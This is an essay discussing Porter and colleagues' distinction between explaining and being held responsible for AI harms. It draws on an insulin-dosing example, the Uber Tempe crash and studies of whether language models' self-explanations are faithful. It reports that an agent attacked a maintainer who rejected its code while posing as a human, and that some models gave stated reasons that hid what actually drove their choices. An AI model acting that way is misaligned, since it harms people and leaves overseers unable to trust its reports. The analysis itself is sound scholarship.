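# Explaining and being held responsible: Zoe Porter and colleagues on two features of accountability for AI

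## The two features of accountability and how the authors define them

Accountability means having to answer to other people for what one has done. Ministers answer to parliaments, and doctors answer to their patients, their employers and sometimes the courts. The word comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, traces it to 1085, when William I required the landholders of England to give a count of what they owned. Citizens now demand accounts from those who govern them instead. In recent years they have also begun to demand them for artificial intelligence (AI), because hospitals, courts and carmakers use software whose outputs can do serious harm, and it is often unclear who should answer for that harm.

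In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) argue that the word "accountability" covers two things, giving an explanation and facing the consequences, and that one can occur without the other. The six researchers published this three-page, peer-reviewed comment online in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 22 September 2022.

The six come from different fields. Zoe Porter has a doctorate in philosophy and works on moral responsibility and the ethics of autonomous systems. Annette Zimmermann is a political philosopher who writes on AI, and Phillip Morgan is a lawyer specialising in tort, the law of civil wrongs. John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli are safety engineers. McDermid has also appeared in court as an expert witness on the safety of complex systems. The University of York's *Project team* page lists these five as members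 of the same research project. The sixth, Tom Lawton, was head of clinical AI at Bradford Teaching Hospitals, which the comment declares as a competing interest. According to the University of York's *Publications* list, all but Zimmermann had already written together on gaps in the safety case for autonomous systems.

Porter and colleagues start from the view, shared by most people in the field, that humans should be accountable for AI. They consider the matter pressing partly because people use these systems for high-stakes decisions in healthcare, criminal justice and transport. Some models also produce outputs that are hard to understand or contest, and a model that learns from biased data takes on the bias. A highly automated vehicle can act without anyone controlling it from moment to moment, which makes it hard to see where human agency lies. Many groups have therefore called for accountability,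 and the six authors ask whether they all mean the same thing by it.

They had good reason to ask. Nine months earlier, Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, had found that use of the term varied widely. The problem is older than AI. In *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*, Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin complain that virtually every author on the subject tries to produce a new definition. The problem also continued after 2022. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, found the term used to mean liability, responsibility, transparency or answerability. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies related to accountability for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and report that writers still use the word interchangeably with transparency,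 explainability or liability.

### Actor and forum

Porter and colleagues start from Bovens's definition of accountability, which several AI researchers had already adopted. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI agents, still used it as a starting point four years later. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

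The actor and the forum can each be a person or an organisation. A forum might be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor's obligation can be formal, as when a court summons an official, or informal, as at a press conference. Bovens's definition excludes other good practices, such as publishing information, which does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. It also excludes consulting the public before a decision, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

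The definition describes a sequence, and Porter and colleagues name its first and last steps, the actor's explanation and the consequences. They don't separately name the middle step, in which the forum questions the actor and reaches a verdict. This step can be divided fairly easily between the other two, since questions draw out more explanation and a verdict that the forum voices is already a response to the actor. But dividing it this way obscures the importance of the forum's power to ask questions. If a company files a long report with a regulator who has no power to ask follow-up questions, it has explained itself to some extent, but Bovens would not count that as full accountability, whatever penalties the regulator might impose.

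### Accountability(explanation)

Porter and colleagues call the first feature "accountability(explanation)", the requirement to give an account of a decision, action or outcome. They place a wide range of work under this feature and note that people in AI ethics often put it first.

The best known are explainable AI (XAI) techniques, which help people describe or approximate how a model reached an output, for instance by showing which features of the input most affected it. Dataset audits examine the data from which a model learned. An audit trail is a record that developers keep as they work. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) say in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that it should include where the training data came from and what pre-release risk assessments found. In a third-party audit, an outsider gets access to material that the developer cannot publish, such as private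 user data, then either vouches for the developer's claims or releases anonymized findings.

Another method on the list is the ethical "black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for one. The box stores time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, what it told its motors to do and what it decided, ideally with the reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

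The last two items work across many organisations. Incident databases collect reports of harm so that other developers and regulators can learn from them. Avin and colleagues point out that a developer that reports its own failures risks its reputation while competitors keep quiet about theirs, so they suggest anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. Reporting obligations address the same reluctance to report by requiring a system's providers to disclose certain things.

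Most of these methods store material from which a person can build an account when a forum asks for one, though strictly speaking they don't provide an account in Bovens's sense. Porter and colleagues want that account to include reasons why a decision was right, as well as a record of what the machine did. Some of the methods also partly address the second feature. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues makes recording the robot's decisions and the reasons for them optional, but requires the name and contact details of a responsible person. An investigator can then contact that person after an accident, although the entry doesn't settle who is to blame. Avin and colleagues likewise hold that audits build trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences.

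### Accountability(held responsible)

Scholars of public accountability, and some moral philosophers, describe the second feature as the possible imposition of sanctions. Porter and colleagues avoid the word "sanction" because lawyers tie it so closely to punishment and coercion that it may suggest too narrow a range of responses, and AI engineers may understand it the same way. For example, the word may seem to exclude an order to pay compensation, which makes up for a loss without necessarily punishing anybody and is often what an injured person most wants.

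Bovens had similar misgivings fifteen years earlier. He thought accountability required the possibility of sanctions of some kind, since without it the actor merely provides information. But he found the word "sanctions" too formal and legal. It would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries obtain redress for people even though they cannot formally sanction anyone. It also made accountability sound like fault-finding, although forums often approve of what they see and sometimes reward it. So he wrote that the actor "may face consequences".

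Others had already objected to "sanction", but Porter and colleagues propose a different replacement, "actively being held responsible for outcomes", which they shorten to "accountability(held responsible)". They mean that the forum expresses a response to the actor. This is usefully narrower than "consequences". If a carmaker's sales fall after a crash because buyers prefer a cheaper rival, the company has suffered a misfortune, but nobody has held it responsible.

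The wording has drawbacks. "Actively being held responsible" seems to require that somebody does respond, whereas Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. For Bovens, a minister whom parliament questions closely and then leaves in office has been accountable. The difference hardly matters to someone designing a complaints procedure, but it matters a good deal to someone counting how often AI developers have been accountable for harm. "Responsible" is also an ambiguous word, and some of the same authors later devoted a whole paper to it, *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025).

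The definition concerns what other people do to the actor, not whether the actor deserves it. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that second question when they write that people should be held responsible "fairly", and that the means of doing so have not yet adapted to AI.

An actor can be held responsible morally or legally, depending on the social setting and the standards the forum uses to judge. In the moral form, people may blame or reproach the actor, withdraw their respect, or demand an apology or amends. They may also praise or reward the actor, which Porter and colleagues count as a way of holding someone responsible. In the legal form, the actor may have to pay compensation or obey a legal order, or may be punished.

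Porter and colleagues call the legal form "liability", meaning subjection to a legal power that can alter one's legal relations to other parties. The idea comes from Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist who in the 1910s divided the loosely used legal term "rights" into pairs of more exact terms. In his scheme, a power is the ability to change a legal relation by choosing to act, and a liability is the position of the person whose legal relations the holder of the power can change. Suppose a landowner posts a letter offering to sell a field. Once the letter arrives, the recipient has the power to create a contract by accepting. The landowner is under a liability but does not yet have a duty to hand over the field. Citizens liable for jury service are in the same position until the court calls them. The opposite of a liability is an immunity, which is freedom from another person's power.

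Hohfeld's term suits the authors' purpose because it doesn't imply blame and covers compensation as well as punishment. It fits less well with the word "actively". In Hohfeld's usage, a company is liable as soon as somebody has the legal power to change its position, even if nobody ever uses that power. But a company that no one pursues has hardly been held responsible in the everyday sense.

### An illustration: the wrong dose

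This invented case borrows Porter and colleagues' example of a system that recommends insulin. A hospital uses an AI tool that suggests a daily dose, mainly from the patient's weight. One patient weighs 70 kilograms and should have about 35 units a day. The ward's new scale reports weight in pounds, the tool reads 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, and it recommends 77 units. A doctor accepts the figure, a nurse gives the injections, and the patient spends two days in intensive care with dangerously low blood sugar. A week later a pharmacist spots the same error on another chart and stops it in time.

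| Who | What account they owe, and to whom | What responses they might face |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's developer | To the hospital and the regulator: how the software handles weight, what tests the company ran, why it judged the tool fit for use | Blame and demands for an apology; a claim for compensation; an order to correct or withdraw the tool |
| The hospital | To the patient and the regulator: why it chose the tool, who connected the new scale, how it trained staff | Loss of public respect; a claim for compensation; an order to change its procedures |
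| The doctor | To the patient, the hospital and the professional body: what the doctor checked, and why 77 units seemed right | Reproach; disciplinary measures; perhaps a legal claim |
| The nurse | To the hospital's inquiry: what the chart showed and when the nurse gave each injection | Perhaps none |
| The pharmacist | To the hospital's inquiry: how the second error came to light | Thanks, praise or a reward |

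The legal entries depend on the country and on facts the story leaves out. The moral entries don't require a court, and the patient may care about an apology as much as money.

Many of the methods in the authors' list would help to fill the middle column. An XAI technique could show that weight drove the recommendation, and an audit trail could show whether anyone had tested the tool with weights in pounds. The law also calls for information of this kind. Bagave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats healthcare systems as high-risk and sets duties for their developers, including technical documentation, records of relevant events and clear instructions for users. None of this contains the doctor's reasons for accepting a dose of 77 units, so somebody has to ask the doctor for them.

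A lawsuit by the patient against the hospital would illustrate Hohfeld's distinction. Before judgment, the hospital owes the patient no fixed sum, but it is subject to the court's power to create such a debt. If the court rules for the patient, the hospital owes the debt from then on. The nurse may have to explain every step to the inquiry and give evidence in court, and still not be blamed by anyone.

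## Why an explanation does not settle who is held responsible

According to Porter and colleagues, people often need an explanation of how an AI system's design or use led to a bad outcome before they can establish whom to hold responsible. But the explanation isn't enough. In the insulin overdose case, an inquiry may find out everything about the scale and the confusion between pounds and kilograms, and the patient may still not know who will apologise or pay. The developer may be right to say that its manual specified kilograms, and the hospital may also be right to say that the tool should have rejected an impossible weight.

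Porter and five colleagues give three reasons for treating explaining and being held responsible as separate features of accountability. More people owe explanations than are held responsible, machines do not themselves explain anything, and different kinds of explanation serve different kinds of responsibility.

### Who explains and who is held responsible

After an accident, investigators want to hear from many people, most of whom did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues give the example of an employee who may have to give evidence in court even though the employer, not the employee, owed the injured person a legal duty. When many people contributed to an outcome, one may end up explaining it while another is held responsible.

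The witness example is a little too convenient, because a witness who describes someone else's conduct isn't answering for anything. Bovens's definition, in which an actor justifies his or her own conduct, would exclude that witness. But the claim still holds without witnesses, as the nurse in the overdose case shows. Porter and colleagues give no figures to support the word "typically", though it is hard to imagine an accident inquiry in which more people faced consequences than answered questions.

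### Three kinds of account

Porter and colleagues distinguish three things a person might offer as an explanation, using the example of a system that recommends insulin. A description reports a decision, action or outcome, for example that the system recommended insulin. A causal explanation gives the cause of an effect, for example that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose. A normative explanation gives the reasons a decision was right or good, for example that simpler treatments had failed to control the disease and insulin would probably preserve the patient's life. Porter and colleagues think accountability particularly needs normative explanations.

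XAI techniques help people give descriptions, for instance by showing that the patient's weight and age counted most towards the recommendation. They can also approximate a causal explanation, such as that the system would not have recommended insulin if the patient's weight had been different. These explanations are approximate because some popular techniques explain a simpler model that stands in for the original. In *Beyond Transparency*, a study of how governments explain their algorithms, Pamuk points out that nothing guarantees that the simpler model is close enough to the original.

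Neither kind of output shows why insulin was right for this patient. A feature may carry a heavy weight only because it correlated with the desired answers during training. The reasons have to come from the people who developed or used the model. Pamuk reaches the same conclusion from political theory, arguing that justifying a decision means measuring it against a standard, and that the model cannot generate the values behind that standard.

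Porter and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that XAI techniques do not "in themselves contribute" to a normative explanation, because XAI can defeat a justification even though it can't supply one. In their philosophical defence of XAI, *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) mention an image classifier that labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it. Anyone who learns this knows that the system had a bad basis for its answer, even if the animal is a wolf. Similarly, if XAI shows that a hiring tool marked an applicant down for her race, the employer has no honest justification left to give.

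Sometimes people also cannot say why a particular output was right. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that rates a child as high-risk because of a parent's postcode or shopping habits. The officials may understand this no better than the parent does. Pamuk would instead have them justify the whole system by explaining why they set it up to optimise a certain measure, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from its use. Porter and colleagues ask for reasons why the machine's outputs were good, but perhaps no one can honestly give such reasons for an opaque model.

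### What moral judgement needs

Moral responsibility requires some causal connection to the outcome, but Porter and colleagues hold that the actor's reasons receive the most scrutiny. Their example is autonomous emergency braking, which stops a car without waiting for the driver and may, in rare cases, injure someone. If the engineers can truthfully say that they had good reasons to include it, which the people affected could not reasonably reject, and that they implemented it diligently, it would be unfair to blame them morally for the injury.

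The engineers in this example defend their decision to fit the system but don't have to defend the particular stop that hurt somebody, so the example fits Pamuk's approach rather well. It also shows that moral judgement needs descriptions as well as reasons. Someone has to use descriptions such as test results and design records to check that the engineers' account is truthful and their work was diligent.

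The phrase "normative explanation" also covers two different things. Porter and colleagues define it as an account of why a decision is right, but when they discuss blame they refer to the reasons the actor believed favoured it. Baum and colleagues distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that really do favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which a person acts and may be false. A doctor might prescribe insulin because the chart shows that simpler treatments have failed, without noticing that the chart belongs to another patient. The prescription would be wrong, but the doctor would have a motivating reason for it. Whether to blame the doctor depends on whether he or she should have noticed the mix-up.

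### What the law needs

For legal responsibility, Porter and colleagues write that "in most cases, bare descriptions are required" and that only some cases call for normative explanations. Their best support is strict liability, which is liability regardless of fault. For example, an employer can be vicariously liable for a civil wrong that an employee commits. The employer cannot escape liability by showing that it behaved well, because only its relation to the harm matters. The rule is meant to ensure that victims receive compensation.

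"Bare descriptions" are too little even under Porter and colleagues' own scheme, because their next sentence says that liability often depends on a causal connection to the harm, and a causal connection needs a causal explanation. Vicarious liability also involves fault more than it seems to. Porter and colleagues' 2025 paper on responsibility describes it as a way of attributing any civil wrong to someone else, so a court must first find that the employee committed one. If that wrong was negligence, the court must still decide whether the employee was at fault, even though it need not decide whether the employer was.

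Negligence is the harder test for the claim, and the 2025 paper calls it the "workhorse tort" of common-law countries such as England and the United States. It has four conditions:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a legal duty of care.
2. The defendant breached that duty, by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same role would have taken.
3. The breach caused the claimant's harm.
4. The harm falls within the scope of the duty.

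Suppose the overdosed patient sues over the doctor's conduct. The doctor plainly owed a duty, and dangerously low blood sugar is the kind of harm that careful prescribing should prevent. Causation depends on whether a check would have stopped the overdose. The argument will mostly be about breach, which means whether a reasonable doctor would have noticed that 77 units was more than double the right dose for a 70-kilogram patient. A description of what happened can't settle that, because it depends on what ought to have happened.

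Porter and colleagues could reply that the court doesn't need the doctor's own reasons to decide whether the doctor took care, because the standard is external. A doctor who believed that the tool never made mistakes wouldn't escape liability by saying so, and one who checked every dose only to impress a supervisor would still have taken care. The court can learn what was on the chart, hear how competent doctors use such tools, and apply the standard itself.

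This reply is mostly right, but it supports only the narrower claim that the law can often do without a normative explanation *from the defendant*. An expert witness or the judge still has to supply the normative reasoning. Defendants with good reasons will also want to give them. If an engineer left out a warning because earlier drivers had so many warnings that they ignored them all, a court would surely want to know that before calling the omission careless.

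Criminal law fits Porter and colleagues' claim somewhat better. It usually requires intention, recklessness or knowledge as well as a forbidden act. A prosecutor can try to prove these states of mind without asking whether the accused had good reasons. Some regulatory offences have no mental element.

The comment contains no count of cases to support the word "most", and whether the word is accurate would depend on what one counted. If people harmed by AI mainly sue in negligence, most of their cases will involve a judgement about how somebody should have behaved.

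### Explanations that come before the decision

Baum and colleagues give explanation a bigger role. They rely on a widely discussed condition of moral responsibility: people are responsible for an action only if they were in a position to know what they were doing. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses an accredited hiring system, which recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. The system is biased, but Herbert has good grounds for believing that it isn't. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. If the system had shown that its ranking was driven by April's race, or even by her college and postcode, he could have become suspicious and checked.

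In a second version, Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary.

The argument supports the view that explanations are often necessary, but for a different reason. Porter and colleagues say an explanation helps other people judge an actor afterwards, while Baum and colleagues say the decision-maker needs it beforehand to be a fair target of blame. A company could easily provide one kind of explanation without the other. It could show Herbert every factor behind the ranking and tell April nothing, or send April a full report on a decision that Herbert made without knowing those factors.

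Baum and colleagues also want systems to give "reason explanations", by which they mean the information a system relied on. They do not claim that the system reasons as a person does. Porter and colleagues would count such an explanation as a description or a causal explanation, so the two groups disagree less than the vocabulary of the 2022 comment and Baum and colleagues' paper suggests. Baum and colleagues do not address legal accountability.

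Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, accept that responsible use requires explainable systems but doubt that explanations help people blame the right party. A system that seems to give reasons may look like something people can blame, and they then overlook its developers. An explanation may also make the affected person look responsible. If a bank's system tells rejected applicants what they would have to change to get a loan, they may seem to control the result, even when they can't change any of it. Porter and colleagues list this paper among those that "to varying degrees" present explanation as helping to hold people responsible, which understates Lima and colleagues' concern that it can hinder this.

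### When a model writes its own reasons

Porter and colleagues say flatly that machines cannot explain. To them, calling a system "explainable" is shorthand for saying that people can use certain techniques to explain it. This view was easier to accept when those techniques produced charts of feature weights than it is now that language models write out reasons for their answers, including why an answer was right.

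The reasons a model gives can stand up to questioning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, asked each model the critical questions that its own argument invited, and had two of the models grade the replies. Only 18% of the graded defences failed any criterion, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. But on at least one dilemma in five, the justification a model presented used a different type of argument from the reasoning before its verdict, so a good argument for an answer may not be a true account of how the model reached it.

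Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested that more directly. They asked one model a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, then showed its answer to a second model and asked the second model to predict the first model's answer about a slightly different patient. The second model made this prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their score divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors and score 25%. Across 18 models, explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to carry some information that those models lack.

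However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A forum that relied on the stated principle would have missed that the victims' sex changed the decision.

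Other tests also gave mixed results. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) studied small open models that said they had rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In only one of three experimental designs did this change the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact. Bigger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that each doubling in model size is associated with a 12-point rise in how often a model's own proposed edit to a text changes its answer. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in small open models but no clear one among commercial systems.

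The claim that machines cannot explain is now hard to defend, at least if explaining means producing a text that gives reasons and is some guide to behaviour. Porter and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, though, because producing an explanation is different from owing one. Suppose the insulin tool wrote a perfectly accurate paragraph about how it arrived at 77 units. That would be excellent evidence for the inquiry, but the patient would still be entitled to ask the hospital why it connected a new scale without testing it, and the hospital would still be obliged to answer.

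In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons a forum can examine, without claiming that it is a moral agent. They trained a version of the LLaMA model on examples of norm-breaking, and 85% of the justifications they sampled from it appealed to self-interest. A system prompt telling the same model to value honesty and fairness reduced that to zero. If the person who writes the prompt can change the reasons the model gives, that person also has something to explain.

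In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest treating such texts as arguments for people to assess. A doctor who reads the model's case for insulin, checks it against the patient's history and accepts it can then give it to the patient as their own reason, but the doctor still owes the account regardless of who or what drafted it.

In the 2025 paper, Porter and colleagues argue that machines can't owe accounts themselves because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a reason based on human practice. People confer the standing to take part in the exchange of reasons, and no capacity of the machine amounts to that standing. This is a safer foundation than a claim about what machines can't do, which may not be true of the next model. But it leaves open that people could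 one day choose to confer that standing on machines.

### Whether transparency helps people evade consequences

Porter and colleagues end by warning that people may hide behind the data from XAI techniques to avoid questions about their reasons. They also warn that companies may be transparent in ways that don't expose them to any real response from others. And while people work on better explanations, it may remain unclear how to hold anyone responsible for harm, leaving injured people with reports instead of the redress they wanted.

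*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that different XAI techniques can give different explanations of the same output. After a crash, a carmaker could pick the explanation that points to human error and withhold the one that points to a design flaw. Lima and colleagues similarly argue that designers could use explanations to scapegoat the algorithm or the people subject to its decisions. Both papers show that this could happen, but neither measures how often it does.

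The comment gives no case of a company that escaped consequences this way. It cites one article, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue, according to Pamuk, that transparency can be ineffective where citizens have no power to sanction officials. This is a weaker claim than the warning that explanations may help the people who caused the harm, because a published report that achieves nothing leaves the injured person no worse off. Pamuk also accepts that transparency may help citizens contest decisions when the alternative is complete secrecy.

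Good evidence would come from comparing similar harms in which companies disclosed different amounts, to see whether those that explained more later paid less or faced fewer orders from regulators. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that companies that disclose more are also more careful. Internal documents showing why a company chose one explanation over another would also help.

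*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in all. In the first, simple explanations made no difference to how much people blamed an AI system, its developers or its users. This counts against the idea that any explanation will draw blame away from humans. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more. A company that controls its own explanations therefore has a motive to leave such details out. But the studies measured ordinary people's opinions rather than court rulings, and they did not test explanations that a company had selected to protect itself.

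## How the distinction bears on AI governance and law

Porter and colleagues hoped that engineers, lawyers and policymakers would come to share a language for stating exactly what each audit or reporting rule was for. Nobody has shown that any law or official guidance relies on the comment. Later scholars do separate explaining from being held responsible, but Bovens and several moral philosophers had done so long before the comment, so the later work isn't evidence of its influence. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between an obligation to justify oneself and being a fitting target of blame. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* applies a similar idea to medical software and credits Bovens and the philosopher David Shoemaker.

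### Whether accountability needs consequences

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) define accountability as answerability in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, which they submitted seven weeks before the comment appeared. They borrow Bovens's actor (whom they call the agent) and forum, but leave consequences out of the definition. In their view, the agent must recognise the forum's authority, since otherwise the agent reports only as a favour. The forum must also be able to interrogate the agent, because people who answer only to their own conscience may be morally responsible but aren't accountable. Finally, the forum's scrutiny must limit the agent's use of power.

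Novelli and colleagues treat consequences as "enforcement", one of four goals that policymakers can pursue together or separately. The other three are compliance with standards, reporting and oversight. Novelli and colleagues make enforcement optional because no world government exists to punish international bodies, and because an ombudsman can often improve officials' conduct just by making recommendations.

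Kun (2025) disagrees in *Can AI be Accountable?*: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun thinks the purpose of accountability is to protect people from those with more power, and that understanding a powerful party's motives doesn't make that party less powerful. Kun's model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and let the twenty-five enforce the charter "with all their might".

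The comment falls between these positions. A law that demands only explanations provides one feature of accountability according to Porter and colleagues, and none according to Kun. Kun's stricter usage has the advantage that a company can't call itself accountable just for publishing reports. *Owning Decisions* follows a philosophical tradition in which "accountability" refers to blame and legal sanctions, while answerability is a separate side of responsibility. To a reader trained in that tradition, "accountability(explanation)" looks like a contradiction, although the clumsy brackets show which meaning Porter and colleagues intend.

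Kun also makes discussion a separate part of accountability and notes that work on AI often leaves it out. The agent knows far more than the forum about the agent's actions, and the forum can often learn the details only if the agent cooperates. This is another reason to name the forum's questioning as a separate step, which the comment doesn't do.

In Kun's account, a forum can sanction an agent for refusing to answer. Kun cites the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who thinks this is the only kind of sanction that belongs to accountability. Porter and colleagues define their second feature as being held responsible *for outcomes*. That definition leaves out penalties for refusing to answer, which are a legal response to the actor but not to the harm.

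### Blame, compensation and rules

Fleisher, Cibralic and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, would divide what the comment calls being held responsible into accountability frameworks, which are the rules by which an institution rewards or sanctions behaviour, and the everyday practices of praise and blame. They think the rules can do things that blame can't. As Tillmann Vierkant describes their proposal, a company could decide in advance that its chief executive will answer questions, apologise and resign if its AI does serious harm, even if the chief executive could not have prevented it. Nobody would then have to find a culprit among hundreds of programmers, managers and users.

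Vierkant (2026), in *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, doubts that such rules can do without some idea of desert. If only their good effects justify them, it's hard to see why they should spare people who had nothing to do with the harm. Fleisher and colleagues reply that there must be some connection to the harm, and that punishing a whole group would seem unfair and damage morale. But fairness normally means getting what one deserves, and their account of accountability was supposed to avoid relying on desert. Vierkant adds that people happily accept some collective penalties. A basketball team suffers for one player's fouls, and when a company pays compensation, its cleaners may miss a pay rise.

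The objection matters for the comment too, because Porter and colleagues want people to be held responsible "fairly" but don't say what fairness requires. The chief executive who resigns under a known rule is treated fairly in the sense that the rule was known, but may not deserve to lose the job.

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, asks who is to blame when an AI system causes harm and who must pay compensation. It argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer entails the other. The comment mentions both blame and compensation, but it divides responses into moral and legal ones, and so groups criminal convictions with orders to pay damages under "liability". For many accidents, the main division should instead be between blame and compensation.

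Accountability depends on who an organisation answers to as well as how it responds. Lechterman cites a finding by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics are therefore arguing about accountability to different groups. An AI company could likewise explain itself fully to a regulator while telling an injured person nothing.

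### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. *Expectation management in AI* identifies her as the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. It found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, for example as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The safety driver, whose job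 was to take over, was looking at a phone.

The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, and also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. But only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

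The outcome fits the comment's claim that more parties owe explanations than are held responsible. The case is hard because the driver was at fault, according to the NTSB, so the prosecution had some basis. But it seems unfair that only the driver was prosecuted. Uber had chosen to put one person in the car instead of two, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention.

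The investigators' explanation could hardly have led to charges against Uber, because the prosecutor had cleared the company eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings. American law also deliberately separates such explanations from liability. A federal statute bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, partly so that investigators can concentrate on safety instead of fault. Porter and colleagues worry that companies may explain themselves to avoid consequences. Here the legislature itself separated explanation from consequences, and for a respectable reason, since people who fear a lawsuit have a motive to keep quiet about what went wrong.

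*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) cites the same crash as an example of a corporation being held liable for its AI. This is partly right, though it seems to contradict the usual account, in which only the driver was held responsible. Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court decided whether it owed them anything. The driver took the criminal blame, and the company paid the settlement. Separating blame from compensation describes this outcome better than the comment's single category of liability.

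### Liability sinks

Four of the comment's six authors later wrote about the position of the person nearest the machine. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn that clinicians may unfairly bear legal liability for errors they have limited control over. In their work on responsibility, Porter and colleagues explain that the nearest human operator is often the easiest to sue. They include a self-driving car's safety driver among those who are often not the most culpable.

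The term "liability sink" has reached a policy debate, though no one has shown that the comment has. Mondaq reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that protects doctors and other health professionals, used the term in calling for law reform. The organisation says a doctor may face a negligence claim for either rejecting good advice from an AI system or following bad advice. It isn't neutral, however, because it represents the people who would benefit from reform, and the Medical Protection Society funded the work by Lawton and colleagues.

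The danger is plausible, but the sink can be an institution as well as a person. The doctor who accepted 77 units of insulin might well have been careless. If the patient sued and won, the hospital would often have to pay as the doctor's employer, through vicarious liability. The doctor would still face the accusation and perhaps a disciplinary hearing, but the hospital would bear a cost that might belong with the developer.

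Better explanations could even make matters worse for the doctor. If the tool had displayed "weight: 154 kg" in large type beside the dose, the mistake would have been easier to catch, so a doctor who missed it would have had less of an excuse.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey of clinicians, gives this some support. Respondents divided liability among the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient after a patient reacted badly to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. When the agent had referred the decision to a clinician who agreed with the agent, respondents gave that clinician slightly more responsibility if the agent had reported low rather than high confidence. They did not treat the patient's documented consent as a reason to shift accountability to the patient. These are clinicians' opinions and don't show how courts would rule.

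Some people want to blame the AI system itself, and the law then has to assign that share of the fault to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault among the parties, first with the AI system included and then without it. The paper discusses, as one option, holding companies liable for AI agents as they are for employees. A company could then no longer escape liability by pointing to its system's autonomy, just as it can't by saying that an employee made the decision.

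A liability sink also requires a human near the machine, and an AI agent may not have one who can be found. *No One to Blame* examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent operated under a human identity. Nobody could identify its operator or demand an explanation or compensation from them, so neither feature of accountability was available.

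### State laws in the United States

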